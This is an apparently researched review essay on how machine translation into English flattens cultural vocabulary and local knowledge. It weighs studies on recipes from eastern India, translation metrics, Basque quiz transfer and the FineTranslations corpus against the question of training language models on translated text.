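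*Lost in Translation* did not establish how much of the loss came from its systems' word-by-word design. *Machine Translationese* repeated the work in 2021 in both translation directions, with systems that could use word fragments. The systems translated the text they had been trained on, which is easier than translating new text. Words outside the 2,000 most common made up 12.1% of the original English and 10.7% of the English that the Transformer produced from French, a fall of about a ninth. The result from Spanish was nearly identical. These losses are far smaller than one would expect from the 2019 vocabulary counts.

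The study also gives counts for single words. When the Transformer translated English text it had already seen in training into French, it used the rarer feminine form *présidente* 617 times, compared with 1,490 in the original French. The count for the masculine *président* hardly changed.

In the 2021 study, systems that translated better generally also used richer vocabularies, so the problem might shrink as translation improves. Later evidence is only indirect. *Lost in Literalism* (2025), which studied English–Chinese and German–English translation, found substantial translationese in over 40% of GPT-4's translations. Translationese is unnatural phrasing, such as word order copied from the source, and a translation can have it and still use a large vocabulary. Machine output evidently still differs from native text, but this finding does not show how many words a 2026 system would lose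 on the same parliamentary debates.

### Recipes from eastern India

Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) built the ELR-1000 collection from 1,060 recipes in ten languages of eastern India: Assamese, Bodo, Ho, Kaman-Mishmi, Khasi, Khortha, Meitei, Mundari, Sadri and Santhali. The recipes include vocabulary, such as words for steaming silkworms, that European parliamentary proceedings largely lack. *ELR-1000* calls all ten languages endangered, though their situations vary widely. Sadri has about 5 million speakers and several commercial systems translate Assamese, while Kaman-Mishmi survives in remote border areas.

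The recipes came from 368 women and 26 men, through an app made by Karya, an organisation that pays rural Indians for digital work. In each area, a coordinator who spoke the language recruited and helped the contributors, and Karya trained both in person. The contributors photographed each stage of a dish as they cooked, added a written or spoken caption, and earned $8.68 per recipe. About two-thirds of the steps have spoken narration. The app also let them record where an ingredient came from, when it was in season and how people stored it. The collection is unusual because the standard test sentences for small languages are mostly translations from English Wikipedia, so they test only whether a system can bring English content back into English.

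Joshi and colleagues had six models translate recipes into English: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.1 and Aya Expanse 8B. Each model translated the recipes twice, once with only a request to translate and once with background on the language and its speakers, sample translations and advice on keeping cultural terms. Native speakers provided translations for comparison.

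| Version | Dish | Utensils |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator | Star fruit and fish curry | Wok, lid, ladle, mortar and pestle, bowl, knife, vegetable basket |
| Gemini, bare request | Bamboo shoot and fish | Pan, knife, cutting board, spatula, bowl, ladle, gas stove |
| Gemini, with background | Star fruit with fish | Mortar and pestle, chopping board, knife, stirring spoon, large cooking pot, cleaver, bowl |

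The machine translation wrongly calls the fruit a bamboo shoot and replaces "wok" with the more general "pan". It also omits the mortar and pestle and the basket, and adds a gas stove. When given background, Gemini got the fruit right and restored the mortar and pestle, but it still included a chopping board, which Joshi and colleagues say hardly anyone in these kitchens uses. The human version also departs from local usage, since "wok" is a Cantonese word and an Indian cook would more likely have said *karahi* or something close to it.

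Other recipes were translated less accurately. Bodo silkworm dishes became dishes of mushrooms or ordinary meat. *Jhingi*, which means ridge gourd, a vegetable, in much of eastern India, was repeatedly translated as prawns or shrimp. This is probably because *jhinga* means prawn in Hindi, the larger neighbouring language.

Some output had almost nothing to do with the source. One Ho recipe explains how to cook drumsticks, the long pods of the moringa tree. The cook picked them herself, learned the dish from her grandfather and recommends it with rice beer. A model turned this into a recipe for a vegetable curry called "Sujani" that left out the grandfather and the rice beer, listed soap nuts as an ingredient and included an instruction to wait for the elderly to wake up. The model also added a note that *sujani* appeared to be a local term for certain greens.

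Across nearly all the models and languages, fluency and comprehensibility scored higher than accuracy and cultural fit. Joshi and colleagues call this "fluent falsehood". It is a serious problem for anyone who collects English training text, because the usual signs of a bad page, such as broken grammar and stray characters, are absent.

They also conclude that models tend to replace local things with globally familiar ones. The chopping board, gas stove and mushrooms fit this pattern, but bamboo shoot is a staple of north-eastern Indian cooking, so in that case the model swapped one regional ingredient for another. Nobody counted how often each kind of substitution occurred. For Bodo and Kaman-Mishmi, where models invented whole recipes, "cultural bias" probably overstates the cause. The models could not read these languages, and when a model guesses, it tends to produce something common.

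The sample is also small, because native speakers translated only three recipes per language, thirty in all. Language models did most of the scoring. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in one place and a pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in another, but in both cases a Gemini model helped to mark a test on which Gemini 2.5 Flash came first. The ranking of models therefore deserves little weight, though the prawn and silkworm examples don't depend on it. Current models would probably do better, particularly on Khortha and Sadri, which are related to Hindi and already gave the better results. Joshi and colleagues did not train a model on the faulty English, so it is an inference that such a model would reproduce errors like the claim that the Bodo cook mushrooms.

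### Known items, badly translated

Models are usually competent in better-resourced languages, so the remaining faults in their translations are less likely to come from misinterpreting the source. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* tested this with CanMT, a set of sentences from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and Kawabata's *The Old Capital*. It covers twelve translation directions among English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, three of them into English, typically with roughly 100 to 150 sentences each. GPT-5-nano scored each translation from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

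Averaged over all directions, GPT-4 scored 5.14, Google Translate 4.50, and NLLB-200, an open system that Meta built for 200 languages, 3.10. GPT-4 scored above its average in all three directions into English, so tests of translation out of English may overstate the problems with translation into English. Accuracy also varied by kind of item. Place names and plants scored highest, at 5.03, followed by organisations and institutions at 4.88, material things such as food and clothes at 4.64, social customs at 4.58, and idioms and other symbolic language at 4.39.

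Models mistranslated some items even after choosing the right rendering in a multiple-choice test, but knowledge still helped. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.11 for accuracy on sentences where it had answered every question correctly and 4.52 on the others. Six other open models showed gaps of similar size. Multiple choice is an easy test of knowledge. The novels are also famous enough that the models may have seen published translations of them, which would inflate the scores.

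Rare terms are the most likely to be mistranslated. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) had specialists judge English translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician, and found that the rarity of a term in existing texts could flag passages likely to contain critical errors. Scholars writing in English have discussed Galen's vocabulary for centuries, but almost none have discussed the names of Bodo dishes.

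Proverbs are a harder test because their message differs from their literal meaning. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested four language pairs and found good translations between languages with similar cultural backgrounds. Language models generally did better than dedicated translation systems. *WISDOM* (2026) had models explain proverbs instead of translating them. The models did best on European and American proverbs, especially English and Italian ones, and even the stronger proprietary models struggled with examples from low-resource languages and dialects. A model that cannot explain a proverb can still translate it word for word, which leaves the reader with a puzzling sentence.

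In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), however, native speakers rated culture-specific test questions translated into English from 14 languages, and for most of the languages they marked a negligible share as poor. A translation counted as poor if it lost important meaning, mistranslated a key or culturally specific term, or misled the reader. Raters might not call a correct but generic word a mistranslation, so a mild loss of cultural detail could have passed as acceptable. Exam questions may also be easier to translate than other text because they are short and tend to use terms with settled English names. Even so, the result is a reason not to generalize too far from the recipe study, since translation into English keeps the main facts for many languages and kinds of text.

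### Distance from English

A large experiment in *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, by Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), shows the gap between languages most clearly. GPT-4 translated 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back, and Llama 2 did the same with 26 languages. The researchers then compared the back-translations with the original sentences, using BLEU to measure shared wording and a neural score, with a maximum of 1, to measure similarity in meaning. These are some of GPT-4's results.

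| Language family | BLEU after the round trip | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54 | 0.96 |
| Slavic | 44 | 0.93 |
| Austronesian | 33 | 0.77 |
| Turkic | 25 | 0.71 |
| Indo-Aryan | 23 | 0.66 |
| Dravidian | 19 | 0.65 |
| Niger-Congo | 16 | 0.36 |

The amount of training text and the distance from English both mattered. A language unrelated to English could do reasonably well with plenty of text, but when text was scarce, languages closer to English in spelling, ancestry and grammar did much better than distant ones. Many low-resource languages of Africa and Asia have little text and are also distant from English.

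The true figures for these models may be lower, because Lin and colleagues discarded about 15% of GPT-4's translations out of English during cleaning, for faults such as added notes and mixed languages. Both models are also old. A larger problem is that the round trip starts from English and cannot show which of the two translations lost the meaning. If "my uncle" becomes *eahki*, Northern Sámi for a father's elder brother, and returns as "my uncle", the score is perfect. If the round trip started from *eahki* instead, it would lose the fact that the uncle is the father's elder brother. The experiment measures general loss of meaning well, but it misses almost all loss of distinctions that English lacks.

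Translation quality depends on the type of text as well as the language. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) tested open models in 24 directions, mostly into and out of English. On specialised texts, the average BLEU score was 40 for law, 27 for medicine and 12 for literature. Some of that drop is harmless, because a novel can be translated well in many ways and BLEU measures only overlap with the reference translation. Their counts of "cultural bias" are harder to use. The detector flags names or listed keywords that appear in only one of the two translations, so a harmless synonym can trigger it.

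### Pronouns, relatives and respect

English is sometimes more specific than the source language. Persian, Turkish and Finnish have one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating into English often has to add a gender that the original never gave. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested this with 3,950 sentences in those three languages and in Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani.

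In some test sentences, the context indicates which gender the translated pronoun should have. One Indonesian example says that Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and he or she wants to be a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose the expected pronoun in 89% of such sentences and Google Translate in 55%. When the context left the gender open, every system's accuracy was near zero. All the systems preferred masculine pronouns where stereotypes could influence the choice, and in sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. Some systems also omitted up to 32% of the text in sentences that required reasoning.

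The near-zero figure partly reflects how the translations were marked. The expected English for an open case was "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few translators would write. GPT-4 also wrote most of the sentences in English, and Google Translate translated them into the six languages before native speakers corrected them, so they test grammar more than anything a Finnish or Persian writer would say. The preference for masculine pronouns is still convincing because the marking treats masculine and feminine pronouns alike.

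Japanese has a related problem, since speakers leave out subjects and objects that the listener can infer. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) describes systems that fill them in wrongly in English, so that a woman becomes "he" or the person who gave the gift becomes the one who received it. The honorific errors it reports occur in translation from English into Japanese, where a system has to choose a level of politeness and often picks the wrong one. In translation into English, the honorific marker disappears, so a tester has no wrong form to count. The same is true of kinship terms. Pardasani and Singh could score Hindi, Tamil and Korean terms as right or wrong because their models wrote in those languages. If the models had been translating into English, "uncle" would have been right every time. The losses that theory predicts most clearly for translation into English are therefore among the least tested.

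### Why quality scores miss flattening

Nobody can read a trillion tokens of translated text, so developers depend on automatic scores. BLEU and chrF++ measure how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. BERTScore compares the two using a neural network's numerical representations of their words, and COMET is a neural network trained to predict how a human would rate a translation.

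Han and colleagues tested these scores on CulT-Eval, a set of 7,959 Chinese-to-English examples, each with a marked cultural expression and a human translation. They compared the scores with human judgements of whether the expression was translated correctly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, COMET reached 0.45, BLEU 0.30 and chrF++ 0.22. All the scores they examined detected omissions. BLEU and the similar chrF did not detect flattening, and BERTScore and COMET detected it only partly.

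The difference follows from how the scores work. In CulT-Eval, the marked expression takes up about a sixth of the Chinese sentence, so omitting it removes a sizeable part of the meaning. Flattening leaves a word in place, so BLEU counts only one mismatch, as with the flatbread that became "bread". COMET and BERTScore penalize a word less when its meaning is close to the correct one, so they deduct little for "pan" in place of "wok". The scores can also miss omissions in long texts. An average recipe in ELR-1000 has about 200 words, so omitting the mention of a vegetable basket would barely change its score.

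The human translations used for scoring can also remove cultural content. One CulT-Eval proverb says that a good horse does not go back to graze on old grass, and the approved English is "A good man never looks back once he has moved on". A system that kept the horse would share fewer words with this version and would probably score lower. CanMT's scoring guide likewise ranks "speak of the devil" above a literal version of the Chinese saying in which the warlord Cao Cao turns up when people mention him. These choices make more sense for someone reading a novel than for training text, because an English model would not learn about the horse and the warlord in the same way elsewhere. Han and colleagues also count added cultural explanation as an error, though a short gloss is one of the few ways to keep a local term intact in English.

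Translations with plain errors can also score well. For *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 Chinese social media posts with machine translations into English and had people rate the translations. In one post, a buyer asks what something cost using the word for "metre", which is internet slang for money. The translation "Teacher, how many meters of this did you buy?" scored 0.88 on XCOMET, a version of COMET. Over the whole set, XCOMET averaged 0.57 for translations without errors and 0.74 for those with severe ones. Literal translations match the source closely, but they are usually wrong for slang.

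This reversal probably doesn't extend to ordinary prose, and Qiu and colleagues balanced their sample to include equal numbers of good and bad translations. But automatic scores also perform poorly on text other than slang. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared four automatic scores with human ratings of 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the eighteenth-century Chinese novel, and found extremely weak agreement on individual passages for all eight models tested. *Be My Cheese?* (2026) reports that automatic scores also failed to reflect badly translated idioms and puns in text that seven models translated from English into fifteen languages.

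Language models are of limited use as judges of these translations. Qiu and colleagues had models rate each translation on the four-level human scale, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-235B was right 32% of the time, GPT-5.5 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. The test used Chinese, one of the best-resourced languages in the world. Web text in a small language usually has no human translation to compare with, so the judge has to understand the source unaided, and a model that mistranslates *jhingi* as prawns may well accept the same error when it rates a translation.

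Even a perfect score for each sentence would miss part of the loss. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that diversity is not a property of a single translation, and that BLEU and COMET were never meant to measure it. "My uncle sold the boat" may be a good translation wherever it occurs. The loss shows only across thousands of pages, where every father's brother and mother's brother is translated as "uncle". Detecting it requires a count over the whole corpus, like Vanmassenhove's for *présidente*, but with a list of words that matter to the people who wrote the pages.

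## Models trained on translated text compared with models trained on native text

Faults in a translation matter for a language model only if they reduce what it learns. If one page mistranslates *jhingi* (ridge gourd) as prawns and fifty others get it right, the model will probably still learn that *jhingi* is a vegetable. Regular losses are more worrying because the other pages repeat them. To measure the effect, researchers have to train models on different versions of a text and then test them. Several groups have run similar experiments, but nearly always with text translated from English.

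### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a developer has an archive of Basque newspapers and a model trained mainly on English. The developer could continue training four identical copies of the model, each on a different text.

| Text added | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The Basque originals | How much the model can learn from the archive as its authors wrote it |
| A machine translation into English | How much survives the usual practice |
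| A careful English translation that explains local terms | How much of the loss a better translation would prevent |
| Unrelated English text of the same length | What the model knew without the archive |

The developer would keep the model's size and training settings the same and repeat each run several times, since chance affects every score. Basque speakers would write questions about people and events in the newspapers, and the developer would ask the models each question in both Basque and English.

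Comparing the two English versions isolates the effect of translation, because both have the same source text and the same training language. Comparing the Basque originals with the machine translation is closer to the choice a developer faces, but it also changes the training language. A model may answer best in the language in which it learned a fact, so the questions need to be in both languages.

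No published study meets all these conditions. Two research groups have kept the source documents and the model fixed and changed only the translation system. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages, most of them European. It included three Swedish versions, two made with large translation models called Tower+ and one with OPUS-MT, a family of much smaller systems. In seven other languages, native speakers rated the largest Tower+ model's translations well above those of OPUS-MT. Yet the language models trained on the three Swedish versions scored almost the same on standard multiple-choice tests.

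Wang and colleagues got a similar result with French, German and Spanish. They translated the same English documents once with NLLB, which worked sentence by sentence, and once with Mistral 7B, a language model that worked on longer passages. Training on the NLLB translations gave an average score of 46.65% on standard tests, and training on the Mistral translations gave 47.16%.

The quality of a translation affects the model trained on it, in ways that a multiple-choice test can miss. Idahl and colleagues had their models complete sentences in five languages and used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to judge their fluency. The models trained on Tower+ translations wrote more fluently than those trained on OPUS-MT translations, in line with the human ratings. Neither group used these comparisons to test knowledge of a minority culture.

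### Translated and native text on standard tests

Idahl and colleagues trained models of about two billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 100 billion tokens each. Some were trained on HPLT 2.0, a collection of ordinary web text in the languages tested, and others on the OPUS-MT translations. On scores averaged across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final score of the models trained on native text after only 28 billion tokens. After the full 100 billion, they scored about 15% higher, roughly the difference between 40 points and 46.

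The gain from training on translated text is strong evidence that such text can be useful training material, but weak evidence about the effect of translation itself, because the two groups of models were trained on different content. The translated text came from the English pages that quality classifiers had scored highest in a web collection, while the native text came from HPLT 2.0, which had gone through a different and less selective process. Idahl and colleagues say that the better English source could explain the whole gain.

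They also defend the comparison as realistic. If a developer filtered native text as strictly as the English pages, hardly any would remain in many languages, so the practical choice is between good translated text and a small or mixed native collection. That is a fair point about how to build a capable model, but it leaves open whether a model learns less from the translated version of a page than from the original.

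The tests may also have favoured the translated text, since many were first written in English. Idahl and colleagues searched the native and translated collections together for the 20 documents closest in meaning to each test question. If the two collections covered the subject equally well, about half of those documents would be translations. Translations made up 82% of them for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 53% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. Training on more documents about a test's subjects gives a model an advantage, though these figures don't prove that this caused the higher scores.

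Each model was also trained only once. A 15% difference averaged over five languages is probably too large to be due to chance, but small differences between the translation systems could be due to chance. None of the five languages is low-resource. The translated collection has 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as much Irish, but the main comparison covers neither language. The benefit of translation therefore remains untested in low-resource languages, where it could matter most.

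The evidence on fluency is mixed. DeepSeek rated the models trained on translations at least as highly as a model trained on native text. People who compared pairs of passages without knowing which model had written them preferred the native-trained models more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translation-trained models more often in Norwegian Bokmål. They made only 482 judgements, including 243 for Swedish and 20 for Spanish, so the Spanish result means very little. Still, their disagreement with DeepSeek is a reason not to rely on its ratings as evidence that training on translations did no harm to fluency.

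### Norwegian idioms and quizzes

Idahl and colleagues then tested knowledge that an English web page is unlikely to contain. They trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian text, two on native collections and two on translations of the English pages. The models had to complete Norwegian idioms in one test and, in another, answer quizzes about Norway and the wider world from NRK, the public broadcaster.

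The native-trained models led on both tests at all eleven points where the researchers measured them, both in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, and in Nynorsk, which has far less text. Each model's eleven measurements come from a single training run, so they are not independent, but the agreement between two native collections and between two written forms makes an accident less likely. The native-trained models also did better across the whole Norwegian test suite, which people had created for the language. However, the translation-trained models did better later in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science.

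The English pages may have contained little about Norwegian television or politics, so the translation had nothing to remove. This is a simpler explanation for the quiz result than cultural loss in translation. The quiz therefore shows what a model misses when translated English replaces native text. It is much weaker evidence about translation into English, where a page about Norwegian politics would already contain the relevant facts and the translator could keep or lose them.

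A good human translator uses a Norwegian idiom where it suits the situation, even if the English has a plain phrase. The machine translations evidently contained too few Norwegian idioms for the models to learn them as well as models trained on native text did, although the English pages may also have had few places where an idiom would fit.

*MELLA* (2025) reports a similar gap in models that describe pictures in low-resource languages. Training on translated descriptions barely improved the models' ability to name culture-specific things in the images. Adding native material about the culture improved this ability without making the descriptions less fluent.

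### What a little native text adds

If a model learns general skills from translated text and local knowledge from native text, a developer might get most of both by training it on a lot of translated text and a little native text. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this. They first trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens of English text and its translations into nine languages. The model did well on standard tests, averaging 44.44% in Swahili, compared with 40.18% for Google's Gemma, which is twice its size.

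They then gave the model COPAL-ID, an Indonesian test of everyday cause and effect that native speakers wrote from scratch. After training on about 150 billion tokens of Indonesian translated from English, the model scored 48.84%, about what guessing would give on questions with two possible answers. Other small models did only slightly better, with Llama 3.2 scoring 52.51% and Gemma 55.01%.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on another 90 billion tokens, half of them general web text in its ten languages. About a tenth of that web text, or some 4.5 billion tokens, was Indonesian, and a few of those tokens may have been repeated. The model's COPAL-ID score rose to 57.61%, with a larger gain on questions in standard Indonesian (from 49.55% to 59.75%) than on those in colloquial Jakarta speech (from 48.12% to 55.46%). Its average on ordinary Indonesian tests rose by only 2.21 points, so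 the new text helped most with the local material in COPAL-ID.

It is less clear which feature of the new text caused the gain. The translated pages were educational, while the added pages came from the general web, where people discuss everyday life much more. Translated text on everyday topics, such as gossip and shopping advice, might have helped too. Wang and colleagues also did not report a model that continued training on translated text alone for the same 90 billion tokens. Because the model had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the extra training alone probably explains little of the gain, but the change in subject matter could explain much of it.

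Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, compared native text more systematically with text translated, again, from English. They trained small Indonesian and Tamil models with 124 million to 774 million parameters, some only on native text and others on translated text. They then trained some of the models in the second group further on native text, using 1 billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil.

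Models trained first on translations and then on native text predicted new native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they also did better than models trained on twice as much native text. The translation-first models matched or beat the native-only models on most tests of identifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Starting with translations therefore looks sensible for a language with little native text.

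Toxicity detection showed the opposite result. The researchers tested it only in Indonesian. The models had to label each passage as hateful, rough or clean. The scores are averages over the three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Text the model had read before learning the task | 124M parameters | 355M | 774M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.0 |
| Translated from English | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
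| Translated, then 1 billion native tokens | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| 4.3 billion native tokens | 52.6 | 53.0 | 54.7 |

Training on billions of tokens of translated Indonesian raised scores by only one to four points over no training. Further training on one billion native tokens closed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining gap. This makes sense if insults depend on local habits, which are hard to learn from translated American web pages. But the models in the bottom row were trained on more than four times as much native text as those above them, so we can't tell from the table whether the translations hurt the other models' scores or those models needed more native text.

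The other tests may have been too lenient toward models trained on translations to detect the loss of a kin term. OPUS-MT scored only 4.6 BLEU from English into Tamil, which suggests very poor translation. Yet the largest Tamil model trained on its output scored 90.6% for sentiment, compared with 86.2% for native text. All the models learned the sentiment task from machine-translated examples, which may have favored models already trained on such text.

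Velasco and Roque also ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote the English in simpler words before they translated it. This resembles the way translation itself reduces the variety of words. One passage explained that "his bark is worse than his bite" describes someone bad-tempered but harmless, and the model rewrote this as "This person is grumpy, but he won't hurt you." Most passages kept their general meaning, but the number of different words in the English fell from 12.7 million to 9.56 million.

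Models trained on translations of the simplified English predicted native Indonesian and Tamil text less well at every size. This weakness barely showed on the other language tasks, where scores usually differed by only a point or two, sometimes in favour of these models. The poorer prediction is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that simplified text makes a worse language model, but the rewriting also invented or dropped some content, so it changed more than vocabulary. Velasco and Roque did not study the transfer of cultural knowledge and make no claim about it.

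### Native Basque text and questions in English

The most useful experiment for judging translation into English is *BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024), although it did not use a translated training corpus. It used 4,756 quiz questions written by Basque speakers, each with three possible answers. About half concern Basque life, such as the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game *pelota*. The rest cover general subjects such as James Bond soundtracks. Professional translators put the questions into English so the researchers could ask the same ones in both languages.

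They compared Llama 2, a mostly English model from Meta, with Latxa, a version of it that some of the same researchers had trained further on Basque text, mainly news. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

| Llama 2 70B | Basque culture, in English | General, in English | Basque culture, in Basque | General, in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
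| Before Basque training | 49.15 | 77.68 | 37.39 | 54.22 |
| After Basque training | 62.61 | 73.62 | 64.85 | 72.24 |

The model learned about Basque life from Basque text and could then answer questions about it in English. Its score on English questions about Basque culture rose by 13.46 points, to about two points below its score in Basque. Etxaniz and colleagues describe this as the first solid evidence of knowledge passing from a low-resource language to a high-resource one. This result weakens one argument for translating minority-language text, which is that English-speaking users cannot otherwise benefit from it.

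Basque training also lowered Llama 2's English score on general questions by about 4 points. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, that score fell by 11 points while the Basque-culture score rose by only 6. A developer with a small model might reasonably decide against Basque training on those results. The scores are also from an older generation of models, and newer models have since overtaken even GPT-4 Turbo, which got 72.17% on Basque culture in English. But the comparison of Llama 2 before and after Basque training does not depend on how good the best model is.

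The researchers did not train a version of Llama 2 on an English translation of the same Basque text, so nobody can tell whether English readers would have gained more or less from translating the corpus. The quiz also leaves out some of the knowledge most likely to suffer in translation, because the researchers had the translators drop questions that required knowing Basque, such as those about words that imitate sounds.

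Etxaniz and colleagues tested two methods of machine-translating the questions. In translate-then-answer, NLLB-200 translated each Basque question into English before the model answered it. In the other method, the model translated the questions itself. In all, they asked the Basque-trained 70-billion-parameter model the same questions in four ways.

| Form of the question | Basque culture | General |
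|---|---|---|
| Original Basque | 64.85 | 72.24 |
| English by professional translators | 62.61 | 73.62 |
| English by the model itself | 60.15 | 70.48 |
| English by NLLB-200 | 46.28 | 65.47 |

The same model answered the same questions in English, translated either by professionals or by NLLB. With NLLB's translation, it scored 16 points lower on Basque culture and 8 points lower on general subjects. The professionals had instructions to look up Basque names in Wikipedia where possible, which NLLB could not do. A name like "James Bond" is hard to mistranslate, but a Basque person or village may be impossible to recognise if the name comes out wrong.

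The model's own translations lowered scores far less, by about two and a half points compared with the professional ones. The model had been trained on a lot of Basque text, so it probably translated more of the names correctly. Much of the loss with NLLB therefore seems to come from the weaknesses of one 2022 translation system, and a better system could avoid it. Even NLLB's translations helped the original Llama 2, which could barely process Basque, though they helped much more on general questions (16.81 points) than on questions about Basque culture (5.29). Earlier studies that tested translate-then-answer only on general subjects probably made it look better than it is.

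### How well facts cross between languages

Later work supports part of the Basque result. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, studied four cultures outside the English-speaking world. Knowledge passed in both directions between English and other high-resource languages, but between English and low-resource languages it passed mostly to English. They suggest that cultural facts transfer more easily when they appear often in the training text, and that these facts rarely appear in English text. Transfer can also be uneven between high-resource languages. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that knowledge often passed less well from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

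A more controlled experiment seems to contradict the Basque result. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They put each fact into the training text a chosen number of times in each of two languages, and then fitted the model's accuracy on questions in one of the languages to

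accuracy = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂

where N₁ is the number of times the fact appeared in the language of the question and N₂ the number of times it appeared in the other language. The ratio 100 × β₂/β₁ gives the value of a foreign mention as a percentage of a native one. If the ratio is 1, a hundred mentions in Arabic help with an English question about as much as one mention in English.

Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9 for a small English–Arabic model and 1.9 for a small English–Russian one. It rose to 5.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model. By this measure, the Basque newspapers should hardly have helped the model answer questions in English.

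The likely explanation is that Basque and English share an alphabet. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that they had no tokens in common, and the model shared almost no facts between them. When they tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart in the other copy, the ratio rose to 82.7. "Julian Retegi" is spelled the same way in Basque and English, so many of the same tokens appear in both languages, while Arabic spells every name in another script. The Basque model was also far larger and had already learned English thoroughly. If shared spelling is what matters, the Basque result may not extend to Amharic or Tamil, and the case for translating into English would be stronger for those languages.

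Gaber and colleagues' remedy was a crude kind of translation. They used a dictionary to replace Arabic words with English ones, one at a time, before the text entered the model, and reversed the process for Arabic output. This raised the ratio to as much as 12.6. Full translation into English would go further and make every fact that survived translation available to questions asked in English. An English-speaking user could therefore learn more from a model trained on a translation with some errors than from one trained on a perfect original, if the model did not carry facts from one language to the other.

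Someone asking in the minority language faces the opposite problem. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text. They first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts, so the model could have learned those facts only from English. They then tested it in Persian on choosing the right answer from five plausible ones, such as an Iranian poet's birthplace from a list of Iranian cities.

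Most facts the model could give in English did not carry over to its Persian answers, and facts about the Persian-speaking world hardly carried over at all. The subjects of those facts were far rarer in the English text. Facts about the few Persian subjects that appeared often in English carried over moderately better. Translating more text into English could therefore help by making local subjects more frequent there, but this model had only 572 million parameters, and larger ones may transfer more. On present evidence, training only on English translations of Persian pages may improve answers for people who ask in English much more than for people who ask in Persian.

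### Does FineTranslations keep cultural content?

Hugging Face says that the translated English text in FineTranslations keeps much of the sources' cultural content. The support InfoQ reports for this claim comes from internal experiments, in which models trained on the translated text performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb, the company's collection of English web pages.

That result is useful to a developer who wants more English text. It suggests that the translations are readable and informative enough to train on, which was not guaranteed for pages machine-translated from over 500 languages. However, InfoQ mentions no test of cultural knowledge, and equal performance on general English tests doesn't show that the models know equally much about small cultures. If 5 questions in a 1,000-question test concerned small cultures, a model that got all five wrong would lose half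 a percentage point, which is easy to miss and could be offset by correct answers to other questions.

The Basque experiment shows that general scores can be misleading. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque slightly lowered its score on general questions in English but greatly improved its knowledge of Basque culture. Across models, however, Etxaniz and colleagues found that those with higher general scores usually had higher Basque-culture scores too, with a correlation of 0.84. They suggest this is because those models were trained on roughly the same balance of local and general text. FineTranslations changes that balance, so the correlation may not hold for models trained on it.

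Equal scores on a general test could also hide a gain, because pages from hundreds of languages must contain local facts that FineWeb lacks. A model trained on the translated pages may answer questions about Faroese fishing or Tamil cinema better than a model trained on FineWeb. Hugging Face's claim may be true, but its results support a narrower one, that the translated pages make good general training text.

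### The missing experiment

The worry about cultural erasure centres on training language models on minority-language text translated into English. Nobody has published a study that trains a model this way and then tests it on the minority's culture.

The closest comparison comes from models trained on images and captions. *Multilingual diversity improves vision-language representations* translated all the captions in a web crawl of 128 million images into English before training, so that the language stayed the same while the variety of the material changed. The design is close to what is needed, and the translation runs in the right direction, but images make the problem easier. If the English caption calls a particular flatbread "bread", the model can still learn from the photograph, which a model trained only on text doesn't have.

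Most of what the missing experiment needs already exists for Basque: a native training corpus, a version of Llama 2 trained on it, and a quiz of local and general questions in Basque and English. Someone would still have to translate the corpus into English, train the same version of Llama 2 on the translation, and ask it the same questions.

The outcome is hard to predict. Errors in names would lower accuracy, as they did when NLLB translated the quiz. But a famous *pelota* player appears many times in the training text, and if the translator gets his name right in most articles, the model can still learn where he was born. People and places that appear only once or twice would not have enough correct mentions to make up for an error. Training on the facts in English would also bring an advantage, which could be large for questions in English and small for questions in Basque.

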